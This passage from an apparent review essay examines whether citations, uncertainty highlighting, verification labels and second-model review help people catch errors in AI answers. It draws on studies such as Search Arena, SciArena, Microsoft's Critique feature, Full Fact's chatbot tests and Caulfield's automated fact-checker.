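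Participants trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones, even though the two looked identical until a participant hovered over the number to see the web address. Participants did that for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). But 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one, so perhaps people who found an irrelevant link also trusted later answers less. The groups may also have differed by chance. The test comparing zero, one and five citations is less reliable than Li and Aral's result because it treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten.

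### Votes for answers with more citations

People also seem to prefer answers with more citations when they choose between answers to their own questions. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on pairs of answers from anonymous chatbots, nearly all of which could search the web. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209 in their statistical model, so an answer one unit ahead on the study's normalized citation scale would win about 55% of the votes against an otherwise evenly matched answer.

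For about 800 conversations in the Search Arena data, a language model also compared the cited pages with the claims they were meant to support. People tended to prefer answers with more supporting citations (coefficient 0.29), and the effect was nearly as large for irrelevant citations (0.27). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

The link between irrelevant citations and voters' preferences is a correlation, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. Answers with many irrelevant citations may cover more ground, and voters may have liked the coverage. Some of the "irrelevant" citations also nearly supported the text, which claimed only slightly more than the source did.

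Researchers who judge answers in their own field are less impressed by the number of citations. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for scientific questions, the coefficient for citation count was only 0.039, and voters preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of its comparisons and separated the number of citations from the variety of sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. Because the effect of citation count changed from slightly positive to negative in the reanalysis, the Search Arena coefficients may also depend on what the model controls for.

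Hou and colleagues then had four open language models judge the same pairs. Although the models could not open the sources, more varied citations raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points, about three to four times the effect on people. If an experiment uses such a model as its judge, a verification pass could therefore score higher for adding sources the judge has never read.

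### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Highlighting seems more honest than a list of links because it directs readers to possible errors. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether highlighting helps people catch those errors. The 192 participants all had degrees, but none had a medical job. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of GPT-4o-mini's answers, four of which were right and four wrong. Everyone saw the same answers and could open links or search the web.

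The participants were in four groups of 48. One group saw no uncertainty information, one saw a single score for the whole answer, and one saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step. The last group saw words shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned them.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' own accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
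| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading made people accept both right and wrong answers more often, by nearly six points each. The overall rise in agreement was statistically significant, but none of the differences in accuracy were. By the formula above, a verification pass would have to remove about 10% of the errors just to offset the effect of the shading on wrong answers. This estimate is rough because it is based on four wrong answers per person.

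Participants who saw step-by-step scores opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. At least one of the paper's confidence intervals for link clicks extends past 100%, so the link figures may be average clicks per question. Agreement with the model didn't rise, so people seem to have used the scores instead of looking things up.

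The experiment may have understated how useful the scores can be, because Villavicencio and colleagues balanced the questions for both correctness and level of uncertainty. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to look uncertain, nobody could have used the scores to tell them apart. Better scores might help, although the tests of token probabilities described earlier suggest that good ones are hard to get for long answers.

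In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting lowered trust, even when the display also marked the model's confident passages in green. Li and Aral asked for ratings, while Villavicencio and colleagues recorded which answers people accepted. In the medical study, people in all four groups reported about the same confidence in the model, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the rise in agreement.

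Unhighlighted text can also mislead readers. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. When a model repeats a false claim in every sample, the method gives that claim a low uncertainty score, so the error looks as reliable as the facts around it.

### Explanations, inconsistencies and labels

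Some visible signs do help people catch errors. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The InkSync warnings from the previous section also helped people keep false suggestions out of their emails. In both cases the reader got something specific to follow up, either a contradiction or new information with a search query for checking it.

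*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents: the full source text, retrieved passages and explanations written by a language model. The explanations let people work quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. Unlike a passage retrieved from the source, an explanation is generated by a model, and it can be as fluent for a wrong answer as for a right one.

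Labels are harder to evaluate because they depend on the check behind them. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) tested an automatic checker on articles about data. Both the checker and the participants recognized nearly all of the sound claims. On misleading claims, the checker matched the researchers' verdicts in only 12 of 29 cases, and the participants did in 15 of 29. Most of the misses were labeled "verified". Twelve of the 22 participants said they trusted the checker more when its results were consistent or matched their own. This is reasonable when errors are independent, but if the same chart misleads both the reader and the checker, their agreement will make the reader more confident in a wrong verdict.

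The option to check an answer may raise people's trust even if they don't use it. In *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025), designers tried an AI tool with source, double-check and compare functions. One said that being able to compare results increased their trust even when the double-check result wasn't available. Such comments describe how much people trusted the tool, not how many errors the functions caught.

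Students interviewed for *Verified, not generated* (2026) trusted AI-written course materials labeled as expert-verified, largely because they knew the person who checked them from tutorials. The paper warns that students could keep trusting the label after the checking has become cursory, for example when material is added faster than anyone has time to check it. It recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when.

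### Microsoft's second-model review

Microsoft has built a verification pass called Critique into Researcher, the Copilot agent that writes long reports. According to Microsoft's help page, GPT writes the report and Claude reviews it before delivery. Claude checks for unreliable sources, gaps in coverage and claims without good citations, then produces an improved version.

Researchers from the search company Perplexity and from universities developed DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten fields. Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher on DRACO than Perplexity's research agent, the best system in the original DRACO paper. Microsoft gives this as a 13.88% improvement, which implies scores of about 57 and 50.

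Comparing Researcher with and without Critique better shows what the review itself adds. With Critique, factual accuracy rose by 2.58 points, less than presentation (3.04) or breadth and depth (3.33). All of these gains were statistically significant.

Microsoft ran the test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the reports against DRACO's scoring guides. GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three judges in the DRACO paper, which is a point in Microsoft's favor, but OpenAI also developed the model that writes the drafts. The factual score doesn't measure the share of claims that are true, and the announcement doesn't show how many correct claims the reviewer removed. It also doesn't report results for GPT reviewing its own draft or using the same extra computation to write a better one. So the gain may come from having a second pass at all, rather than from using a second company's model.

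Microsoft also did not report whether users catch more of the remaining errors. Even so, one of the first commenters on the announcement wrote that Copilot was evolving into "decision-grade intelligence".

### Business leaders who check one AI with another

Some managers seek a second opinion on AI answers themselves. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026), an article in the trade publication ITPro, describes a survey of UK business leaders by the market research company GWI. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% said they had based a major decision on an AI insight that proved wrong or misleading. The reported consequences included delayed decisions (36%), customer complaints (35%) and financial losses (26%, which the article mistakenly calls "more than half").

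GWI presented this as its own research, so it presumably paid for it. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. In its marketing article *The AI trust problem*, it warns that unreliable data undermines trust in AI products and offers a partnership with GWI as the solution.

The survey recorded what leaders remembered and were willing to report, and nobody checked their decisions or the AI outputs behind them. The 56% figure covers all wrong insights, whether or not a second AI had approved them, so it can't show that cross-checking fails. The better reason for caution is that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, as Kim, Garg and colleagues found in the work described earlier. A manager who sees two products agree may wrongly count that as two independent opinions.

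### Confident answers that change from day to day

A person who asks a chatbot a question once can't see whether it would have answered differently the day before. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested this in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) by putting the same questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the replies to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

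Full Fact found that many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, which is less alarming than the title suggests. They also presented outdated information as current, and described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Without a caveat, readers get no hint that there is anything to check.

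Asking again on another day is a slow version of the sampling check described earlier. Like that check, it can expose an answer that changes, but not an outdated benefit rate that the chatbot gives every day.

### Caulfield's case for automated fact-checking

Mike Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, is far more optimistic about automated checking. He has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers. After tuning his latest agent on a couple of hundred other examples, he ran it overnight on 82 photos from X in November 2026. He read all 82 results and called them "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do".

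His published examples are impressive. In one, the agent checked a photo that supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found an interview in which Gomez said they first met around 2009. It also noticed that the shelf held Xbox copies of the game, which weren't released until June 2005. The agent concluded that the photo was fake. The image also carried SynthID, a hidden watermark that identifies AI-generated pictures, which confirms the conclusion independently because the agent couldn't read it.

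This evidence is a demonstration by Caulfield, who built the system. Its strengths are that the photos were new, the agent worked unattended and the published checks are unedited. But Caulfield judged the results himself, did not report how many errors the agent made and did not compare it with human fact-checkers or simpler systems. The examples he chose can show what the agent can do, but not how often it is wrong. To measure that, other fact-checkers would have to open the links and score all 82 verdicts without knowing who or what had produced them.

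Caulfield writes that the checks still need human validation, and he expects all fact-checkers to be supervising mostly automated work by mid-2027. How well that works will depend on how carefully the supervisors read. A supervisor who gets 82 well-cited verdicts every morning will be strongly tempted to approve them without opening the sources. In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants looked at the citations for fewer than one answer in ten.
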